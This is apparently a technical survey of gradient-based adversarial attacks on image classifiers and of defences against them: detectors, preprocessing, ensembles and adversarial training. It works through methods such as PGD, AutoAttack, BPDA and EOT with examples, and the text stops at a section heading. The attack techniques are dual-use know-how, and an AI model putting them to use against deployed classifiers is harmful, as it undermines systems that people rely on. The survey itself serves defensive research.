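# Defences against gradient attacks on image classifiers: detection, preprocessing, diverse ensembles, momentum and adversarial training

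## Gradient attacks and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. For an image classifier (a neural network that takes pixel values and outputs a class such as "dog" or "truck"), the change can be too small for a person to see. Attackers usually compute it from the model's gradients, the rates at which the model's error changes as each pixel value changes. Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade. Many looked strong when their designers tested them with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, but lost most of that strength when someone attacked the defence itself.

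In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences that leading conferences had recently accepted. One defence, which used an unusual network component called k-Winners-Take-All, had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack, and they reduced it to 0.16%. Almost all of the thirteen teams had already tried to break their own defence, so carelessness is a less likely explanation. A figure for accuracy under attack means very little unless the reader knows which attack produced it, how large a change to the image it allowed, and what the attacker knew.

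### The budget and the one-step attack

Most work on images defines a slight change with an ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") bound, which lets the attacker change every pixel value, but none by more than a budget ε. The most common budget is 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under this budget a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A real attacker doesn't have to obey this limit and could, for example, rotate the image instead. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), but they keep the limit because it makes a defence's claim testable, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

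The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the model's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for every pixel value. FGSM uses only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. With a large ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

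A linear classifier shows why such small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value by a weight, sums the products, and answers "dog" if the total is positive and "truck" if it is negative. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Moving one value by 8/255 shifts the score by about 0.0003, which is nothing. But the attacker chooses the direction separately for each value, so all 3,072 shifts push the same way:

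3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A score of 0.9 for "dog" becomes −0.06, and the answer flips. If the score is the log-odds of "dog", this shift flips any decision made with less than about 72% confidence. On a 64×64 image with weights of the same size, the shift is four times as large and also flips decisions made with 97% confidence. The shift equals ε times the average weight size times the number of values, so it grows with the image even when the limit on the change to each pixel stays the same.

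Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect. If each of the 3,072 shifts has a random direction, they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.017, roughly 55 times less than under the attack. So a model that classifies noisy photographs well may still be very vulnerable to attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are vulnerable because they behave nearly linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) weakened that explanation somewhat. It examined networks along straight lines leading away from an image and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. FGSM still fools ordinary networks, but if the loss curves along the way, several short steps, each with a fresh gradient, should increase it more than one long step.

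### PGD, step by step

This is what PGD does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. The attack begins at a random point within the budget: each pixel value gets a random nudge between −ε and +ε. It then repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each step moves every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then keeps the image within the budget ε. Under an ℓ∞ bound, it clips any pixel value that is more than ε from the original back to the edge of the budget. Implementations also clip values to the valid brightness range. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255 on small colour photographs, so a pixel value reaches the edge of the budget after four steps in the same direction. Their hardest test ran for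 20 steps.

The random start matters because the gradient at the original image can be misleading, and a small displacement often avoids the problem. Attackers use restarts for the same reason. They rerun the attack from new random points, and an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails on it. One of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST models classified 93.2% of images correctly under a single run of 40 steps, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. The procedure has hardly changed since. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps, a random start and three restarts, and keeps the worst result for each image.

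Mądry and colleagues tested how close PGD comes to the best possible attack by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The end points were far apart, but the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture has held up fairly well for models with usable gradients. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) tested a search rule that explores more widely, and it beat a tuned version of PGD on all but one of 64 robust models. On the 17 of those models trained for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class dataset, the gain was never much more than one percentage point. PGD falls much further short of the best attack when a defence has spoilt the gradients.

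### What robust accuracy measures

Most of the evidence on defences comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. Researchers usually test on its 10,000 held-out images, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 images. Random guessing scores 10%.

A defended model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share of the full test set that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Papers sometimes report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) defines this rate over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so robust accuracy and attack success rate do not add up to 100%.

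The table shows what Mądry and colleagues measured on one CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255. They had trained it on adversarial examples.

| Attack | Model from which the attacker takes gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A second copy, trained the same way | 64.2% |
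| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained on unmodified images only | 86.0% |

The network is the same in every row, and so is the budget in every attack. A paper could honestly report 86% or 46%.

Each of these figures is an upper bound on the true robustness, because an attack can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. A better attack can therefore only lower the measured robust accuracy. Checking every possibility is infeasible, since a single CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 17 permitted levels each, which gives up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ allowed variants.

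Certified defences provide a proof that no change within a given radius alters the model's answer on a particular image, so one counterexample refutes the claim. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample cannot refute an empirical claim such as "50% robust accuracy", which already allows for thousands of failures. Proofs would be preferable if they covered large enough changes. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), the certified radii from randomised smoothing, a leading method, are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see. Most of the field therefore still tests defences by attacking them and counting the failures.

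Robust accuracy is also an average, so it can hide images that are much easier to attack than others. Jung and Szyller relabelled 1% of the training images with a wrong but plausible class, choosing images that they expected to lie near a decision boundary, and then used standard adversarial training. They next used PGD to perturb those images so that the network would assign their original labels. This worked on 91.10% of the images whose false label the network had learned, compared with an attack success rate of 36.82% on ordinary test images. The comparison is somewhat biased, because they had picked the images for weakness and given them false labels, but it still suggests that high robust accuracy does not guarantee robustness on any particular image.

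### What the attacker knows, and what the gradients hide

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and gradients, as well as the defence mechanism. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be a score for each class or just the final label. Carlini and colleagues hold that a defence should withstand white-box attacks. They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should be secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except something small and replaceable, such as a key.

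An attacker without access to the weights can train a substitute model and attack that instead. The resulting images often fool the target too, which is called transfer. Its strength depends heavily on how closely the substitute resembles the target, as the last two rows of the table show. Tramèr and colleagues warn against relying on transfer to test a defence, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time and so can seldom disprove a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%.

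A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so it should never do worse. When a white-box attack is weaker than a black-box one, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but adversarial examples still exist close to the original image.

Masking can result from limited numerical precision. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient of the loss is so close to 0 that a computer working in single precision rounds it to exactly 0. PGD moves according to the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the image unchanged. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits (the class scores it converts into probabilities) by a large constant can cause this. The highest score stays the highest, so no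 decision changes, but the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, which scored 79.67% against a version of PGD using cross-entropy but 40.22% against an assortment of attacks.

K-Winners-Take-All masks gradients by design. Each layer of the network keeps only its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values remain, so the loss breaks into many small plateaus, and the gradient at any point describes only the plateau it is on. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradient estimates over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image and followed the average for 100 steps. This smoothed out the plateaus and produced the drop to 0.16%. The network had also been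 adversarially trained, which normally gives a fair amount of real robustness, so adding K-Winners-Take-All had made it less robust.

Carlini and colleagues list some cheap checks for this sort of trouble:

- Many small steps should beat one big step.
- A larger budget should never make the attack less successful.
- With a budget of 0.5 of the brightness range accuracy must fall to guessing, since the attacker can turn any picture solid grey.
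- Gradient attacks should beat attacks that use no gradients.
- Doubling the number of steps should not turn up new adversarial examples.

If a check fails, something is wrong with the attack or its settings. An attack that passes every check can still be the wrong one for the defence being tested, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified. The attacker can use any knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model, the stated rules on budget and access. The attacker might replace a non-differentiable part with a smooth approximation (BPDA), average gradients over the defence's random choices (EOT), or write a new loss function. By Tramèr and colleagues' account, the share of defences tested by their authors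 with an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. The problem with the thirteen defences they examined was mostly how the tests were done. Authors commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering how to adapt it to their own.

### AutoAttack and why it is not enough

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, to test defences without any tuning by the user. They blamed many bad evaluations on PGD's fixed step size, the use of cross-entropy loss, and the habit of running only one kind of attack.

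The first, APGD-CE, is PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, and then resumes from the best point found. (It also includes a momentum term, which carries part of the previous step into the next.)

The second, APGD-T, uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this is

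DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the true class's logit, the maximum runs over all other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying every logit by a constant changes the top and the bottom of the fraction equally, so the trick that defeats cross-entropy has no effect here. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

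The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran the set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model fell by only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. Using several attacks mattered because some failed on models that others broke. One model scored 89.48% under APGD-CE but 0.00% under both APGD-T and FAB. On another, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

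AutoAttack is still widely used to test defences. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the current standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommended it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack.

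AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of some recent defences that give the classifier a second, "dummy" class for every real one. A CIFAR-10 model of this type produces 20 scores instead of ten. It is trained to put adversarial images of dogs in the dummy dog class, and at prediction time the system counts "dummy dog" as "dog". AutoAttack alters an image to push the true class's score below the highest of the others. The easiest way to do that is to raise the dummy's score, which leaves the final answer as "dog". *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, March 2026) introduced a loss that lowers the scores of the true class and its dummy together. The accuracy of a leading defence of this type fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52% under DAWA, with the same perturbation budget of 8/255. AutoAttack fell short mainly because it had the wrong objective, so running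 it for longer would not have fixed the problem.

Other defences have caused AutoAttack trouble in more familiar ways. It left a k-Winners-Take-All network with 18.50% accuracy, whereas Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0.16%, though on a different network, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Defences that run an optimisation while classifying each image are also difficult to test with AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) re-tested nine of these and found that the original evaluations had significantly overestimated the group's robustness.

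Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is convincing for a fixed script, which a defender can always design around, but less obvious for a program that reads the defence's code and writes a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) gives language-model agents that task. Success is easy to check by measuring the defended classifier's accuracy on the images the agent returns.

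### Five families of defence

Detectors add a test that rejects inputs it identifies as adversarial instead of classifying them. Preprocessing changes every image before classification, for instance by compressing or denoising it, to try to destroy the perturbation. Diverse ensembles combine several models trained to differ, so that a change that fools one should not fool the rest. Momentum-based methods keep a running, decaying record of past quantities, such as gradients or weights, to steady training. Adversarial training, which produced the network in the table above, computes adversarial examples against the model's current weights and trains the model to classify them correctly.

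## 2016–2017: the first detectors and the first attacks built against them

In 2016 and 2017 several research groups tried to detect and reject adversarial images, because nobody had found a reliable way to classify them correctly. Rejection is good enough for many uses. For example, *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) suggested that a face-recognition system could call in a human whenever its detector flagged an image.

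Detection also looked like the easier problem. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial images must follow a different distribution from the training images, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. They concluded that a suitable statistical test will find the difference given enough examples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, made a similar argument in geometric terms. Natural photographs occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations. An adversarial change doesn't alter what the picture shows, so it should push the image off that surface.

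The statistical argument has a gap. At best it guarantees a difference between large batches of natural images and large batches from some particular attack. It doesn't follow that a single image will look odd, or that an attacker who knows the test can't find images that pass it. (A 2021 proof later showed that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.)

### What the detectors looked for

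Grosse and colleagues trained a network, computed adversarial images against it, and trained a new network with an extra class for those images. On MNIST, the new network put over 99% of FGSM images in the extra class, along with 84% of images from JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Clean accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. Gong, Wang and Ku left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate network to tell natural images from adversarial ones.

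Metzen and colleagues built a detector as a small network branching off the middle of a classifier, so it took the classifier's internal values as input instead of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was above 90% against every attack that had cut the classifier's accuracy below 10%. They also attacked their own detector, using gradient steps that simultaneously raised the classifier's error and lowered the probability of an attack estimated by the detector. This attack changed each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255, but it left the detector close to the 50% accuracy of guessing and the classifier less than 30% accurate. They then trained a detector on newly generated attacks of this kind, and its accuracy stayed above 70%.

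Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ranked by how much the training images vary along them. They rescaled the patterns to have equal spread and found that adversarial images had unusually variable coefficients on the lowest-ranked ones. This difference separated FGSM images from natural ones perfectly on three datasets. Against a multi-step attack on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was 92.8%. AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial image looks more suspicious to the detector than a random natural one, so guessing scores 50%. They also tried to evade the detector, but failed on every MNIST digit and on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

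Two other groups used PCA. Li and Li applied it to a network's hidden layers and passed the results through a chain of simple classifiers, any of which could reject the image. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the chain caught more than 85% of adversarial images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal discarded the low-ranked components before classification so an attacker could not use them.

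Grosse and colleagues also tried maximum mean discrepancy, a distribution test that estimates whether two batches of images could have come from the same source. It gave a confident answer with fifty FGSM digits. But the test can only show that a batch contains adversarial images, not which ones they are.

Feinman and colleagues proposed two measures. The first is a density estimate:

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

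Here φ(x) is the list of values in the network's last hidden layer, the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of the class the network assigned to x, and σ sets how quickly a training image's influence fades with distance. If the network classifies x as a truck but φ(x) is far from the hidden values of all the training trucks, K is small and x is suspicious.

The second measure uses dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units during training. Feinman and colleagues left it on after training, ran each image through the network 50 times, and measured how much the outputs varied. Together the two measures reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10.

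### Ten schemes against three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten schemes from seven papers. Nine are described above, and the tenth, also by Li and Li, blurs each image before classifying it. They considered three attackers. The first doesn't know there is a detector. The second has white-box access to the classifier and the detector. The third knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has to build attacks on a copy and rely on them transferring to the original.

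Their attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer, by minimising

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the square of the change's Euclidean (ℓ2) length, and the length itself is called the distortion. The second is a loss that stops falling once the chosen class has the highest logit by a set margin, and c balances the two. A good defence should therefore increase the distortion an attacker needs. On an unprotected MNIST network the average distortion was 2.05, or a typical change of about 19 brightness levels per pixel. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.169, or less than one level.

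To fool a detector as well, Carlini and Wagner usually treated the classifier and detector as one classifier with an eleventh class, "adversarial", whose score was

(D(x) + 1) × (the highest ordinary logit)

The eleventh class's score is the highest of the other ten logits multiplied by 1 + D(x), where D(x) is the detector's score, positive when it rejects the image. If the highest logit is 10, the eleventh class scores 12 when D(x) is 0.2, which makes it the predicted class, and only 8 when D(x) is −0.2. An ordinary attack that targets any of the first ten classes therefore has to evade the detector too.

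| Scheme | Attacker unaware of the detector | Fully informed attacker: distortion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: catches 98.5%. CIFAR-10: catches 70%, with 40% false alarms | MNIST: 2.26, up from 2.05. CIFAR-10: under 5% more |
| Separate network on pixels | MNIST: catches 98%. CIFAR-10: as above | MNIST: 2.31, up from 2.05. CIFAR-10: under 5% more |
| Network on hidden layers | CIFAR-10: catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: 0.227, up from 0.169 |
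| PCA on pixels | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: attack succeeds using only high-ranked components |
| Discarding low-ranked components | – | MNIST: less than for almost any ordinary convolutional network |
| PCA on hidden layers | False alarms: 92% on MNIST, 98% on CIFAR-10 | – |
| Distribution test | Fails with 100 MNIST images and with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | – |
| Density estimate | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.81, up from 2.05 |
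| Dropout uncertainty | Catches 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | MNIST: 3.68, up from 2.05. CIFAR-10: 1.1, about five times more |
| Blurring | MNIST: undoes 80% of attacks | No increase |

In the first row, the extra class caught 98.5% of attacks from someone who didn't know about it but none from someone who did, and the informed attacker needed only 10% more distortion. This row shows the flaw in the original evidence most clearly, because a detection rate measured with attacks that ignore the detector is very weak evidence of how well it works against an attacker who knows about it.

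Some schemes failed even against the unaware attacker, because their designers had tested them on weak attacks. The hidden-layer detector caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but did much worse on the stronger attack. (Carlini and Wagner trained it on a fixed set of adversarial images, so their result doesn't directly cover the hardened version.)

The PCA result on MNIST was an artifact of the dataset. The digits sit in the middle of the frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the lowest-ranked components consist mostly of those pixels. Typical attacks make them slightly positive. This probably also explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel found every FGSM digit to be more than 10 billion standard deviations from normal, since the natural variation was close to zero and any change looked enormous by comparison. An attacker can evade the detector by leaving the border pixels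 unchanged, which Hendrycks and Gimpel did not discover when they tried to evade it themselves.

The density estimate failed on CIFAR-10. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density than the original photograph, so by this measure it looked more natural. This result counts against the idea that adversarial images leave the manifold of natural images.

Dropout uncertainty was the hardest detector to defeat. The eleventh-class trick failed against it, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner found that the uncertainty score was badly scaled for gradient descent, so they dropped it from the attack. Instead, they sampled many fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that fooled all of them. If every version gives the same wrong answer, the uncertainty is low and the detector doesn't flag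 the image. This succeeded 98% of the time. The attack was harder because fooling many random versions is about as difficult as fooling a separate network by transfer. Still, the distortion of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 is only about five brightness levels per value, and people could not see it.

Hiding the detector's parameters helped little. Against the detector that adds an extra class, an attacker without access to the parameters succeeded 98% of the time on MNIST with a distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of transfer attack on an unprotected network. Against the dropout detector, the attack transferred 90% of the time, and increasing the distortion by 15% raised this to 98%.

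Carlini and Wagner advised designers to test with strong multi-step attacks, to show that an attacker who knows the defence also fails, and to test on more datasets than MNIST. They also asked designers to report false-alarm rates alongside detection rates, ideally the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, and to publish their code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten schemes because they had received no code for them.

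### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) proposed a detector that needs no adversarial images for training. It simplifies ("squeezes") the image, classifies both versions, and rejects the image if the two predictions differ too much. One squeezer reduces the colour depth. With one bit per pixel, everything below half brightness becomes black and the rest white, so raising a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1 has no effect on the squeezed image. Another squeezer replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated specks. A third averages similar patches from across the image.

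The detector adds up the absolute differences between the network's class probabilities for the original image and for the squeezed one. If the network gives "dog" 90% and "truck" 10% on the original, but 20% and 80% after squeezing, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The maximum is 2. If there are several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. The designer sets the threshold so that about 5% of natural images exceed it. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so the detector would reject the image in this example.

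Xu and colleagues tested their detector against eleven attacks that took no account of it. It caught 98% of successful adversarial images on MNIST, and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. On CIFAR-10, however, it caught only 21% of FGSM images and 55% of those from the basic iterative method, which is essentially PGD without the random start. False alarms can also outnumber detections. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with an 85% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate will catch 85 of the 100 adversarial images in every 100,000 and reject about 5,000 natural ones.

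He, Wei and colleagues, in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), attacked an earlier configuration with two squeezers, colour reduction and median smoothing. They left colour reduction out of the gradient calculation because its rounding gives no useful gradient. They restarted the search from many random points, kept only images that passed the complete detector, and found an adversarial version of every image they tried. The table shows the average distortion.

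| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median smoothing alone | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Colour reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Detector using both | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10 the combination was easier to beat than colour reduction alone. One possible reason is that the predictions for an image near a decision boundary can be close enough to pass even if the classifier still labels the colour-reduced version correctly. The adversarial images even had a lower average suspicion score (0.168) than the original photographs (0.225).

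Xu and colleagues replied that the attack could change pixels without limit and often produced unrecognisable digits. Using a different MNIST network and a much stricter threshold, they measured a success rate of 68% when any wrong answer counted as a success. This fell to 1% when they capped the change to each pixel at 0.3 of the brightness range. Their objection is fair for MNIST, where a distortion of 4.76 means a typical change of over 40 brightness levels per pixel, but much weaker for CIFAR-10, where a distortion of 0.601 means a change of fewer than three levels. They didn't run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 because they had no suitable implementation of the third squeezer. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the joint detector with minimal visual distortion.

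### Specialists and combined detectors

In *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, Abbasi and Gagné (2017) noticed that FGSM images from any one class are mostly misclassified as one of a few other classes. For each class, they grouped the classes that accounted for at least 80% of these confusions and put the remaining classes in a second group. They trained one specialist network on each group and a generalist on all classes. With ten classes, that makes 21 networks, and exactly 11 of them are trained on any given class.

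If all 11 networks trained on a class vote for it, the system averages their predictions and is usually confident. Otherwise it averages all 21 networks. The ten that never trained on a given class should give it almost no probability, and at least one of the other 11 votes for another class, giving this one at most one half. The average is then at most about 10.5/21, or 50%, so a confidence threshold of 50% rejects nearly every image without a unanimous vote. The method worked well against adversarial images made on a separate network.

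Warren He and colleagues added up the losses of every network that could vote for their chosen wrong class and minimised the sum. On MNIST they got unanimous, highly confident wrong answers for every image, with an average distortion of 3.87. Fooling a single network at comparable confidence took 3.65, so the 20 additional networks raised the required distortion by only about 6%. They didn't attack the CIFAR-10 version because its networks were too inaccurate to be confident even on natural images. *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) presented a later version of the defence and reported considerably lower white-box attack success than for a single network or an ordinary ensemble.

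Hendrycks and Gimpel had hoped that several imperfect detectors together would be much harder to evade than any one of them. Warren He and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three detectors from separate papers: the separate network that examines pixels, the network that examines hidden layers, and the density estimate. The system rejected an image if any of the three did. The distortion needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. This was still invisible, and only slightly more than the strongest detector required alone.

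The detectors missed too many of the same images. Images made to evade only the hidden-layer network also evaded the density estimate 92% of the time and the pixel network 51% of the time. Testing three combinations can't show that every ensemble would fail, and from 2019 other researchers trained ensemble members specifically to disagree.

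## 2017–2018: preprocessing the input and hiding the gradient

Feature squeezing compared a network's predictions on an image before and after simplifying it. A preprocessing defence uses the same kinds of simplification but classifies only the simplified image. If g is the simplification step and f the classifier, the defended system computes f(g(x)) for every image x. This step is meant to remove the attacker's small changes along with other fine detail. The simplified image should still look much like the original, so an existing classifier can often handle it without retraining.

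Several of these defences held up well against PGD when their designers tested them, but mostly through gradient masking.

### Breaking, randomising and shrinking the gradient

PGD uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each original pixel value, which in these systems has to be calculated through the cleaning step. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways this calculation can fail.

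Several preprocessing defences hide the gradient by rounding the input. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. JPEG compression describes each 8×8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which removes the faint ones. Thermometer encoding replaces a pixel value with a row of bits, each of which is 1 if the value exceeds that bit's threshold. With ten thresholds, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wanted to disrupt the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples. With any of these methods, a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the method's output unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

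Random preprocessing makes the gradient unreliable. Xie and colleagues took images 299 pixels wide, resized each to a random width of up to 330, and placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros. This gives about 12,500 combinations, and the gradient for one can be a poor guide to another. Guo and colleagues tried random cropping and rescaling, along with two random, non-differentiable methods: total-variation minimisation, which deletes random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as the remaining pixels allow, and image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images.

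Defences that use generative models can make the gradient too small or too large to be much use to an attacker. PixelDefend uses a model that assigns probabilities to images, and searches for a highly probable image close to the input. Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture. It searches for the z whose picture is closest to the input and classifies G(z) instead. These searches take many steps, and the gradient through them is a product with a factor for every step. The product of a hundred factors is about 0.00003 if each is 0.9, and nearly 14,000 if each is 1.1.

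### Getting a usable gradient back

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with broken gradients. Let ℓ(z) be the classifier's loss on an already cleaned image z. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ ℓ(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ℓ(z), taken at z = g(x)

where J(x) is the table of rates at which each cleaned pixel value changes with each original one. If g rounds, every entry of J is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But a cleaning step is supposed to leave the image nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that leaves its input exactly unchanged is the identity, and its table of rates is the identity matrix. Putting that in place of J gives

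∇ₓ ℓ(g(x)) ≈ ∇ℓ(z), taken at z = g(x)

In other words, the attacker cleans the image for real, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it to the original.

Suppose an image has just two pixel values, 0.36 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the defence rounds each to the nearest tenth. The classifier takes the rounded values a and b, computes

score = 4a − 4b + 1

and answers "dog" if the score is positive. The rounded values are 0.4 and 0.5, so the score is 0.6. Changing either pixel by 0.001 has no effect on the rounded values. The true gradient is therefore exactly zero, and PGD stays wherever it started.

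With the identity as a stand-in for rounding, the gradient of the score is (4, −4), so the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second. After one step of 2/255, the pixels are at about 0.352 and 0.548, and their rounded values are unchanged. After two steps, they are at about 0.344 and 0.556, which round to 0.3 and 0.6. The score is now −0.2 and the answer has flipped, with each pixel having moved by 4/255, half the usual budget of 8/255.

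The attacker uses the approximation only in the backward pass, to compute gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that using it in the forward pass too made the attack far weaker or completely ineffective, presumably because the attack then targets a system without the real defence. When g is not close to the identity, the attacker needs a different smooth approximation. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues replaced each switch with a ramp that rises as the pixel value passes the threshold.

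Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t, the attacker wants an image that does badly on average over t. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇ₓ E[ℓ(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ ℓ(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ₓ ℓ(tᵢ(x))

where the sum runs over k random draws of t. Suppose that for some pixel the gradient is +3 on half of the draws and −1 on the other half. The average is +1, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but a single draw gives the wrong direction half the time. An average of ten draws is wrong only about 5% of the time.

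The third technique, reparameterisation, applies to defences that search for a similar image. The attacker looks for an adversarial image among those that the search should leave unchanged, which avoids computing a gradient through the whole search. Against Defense-GAN, the attacker adjusts z until G(z) is close to the original photograph but the classifier gets it wrong. The gradient then has to pass through the generator only once.

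### Nine defences from one conference

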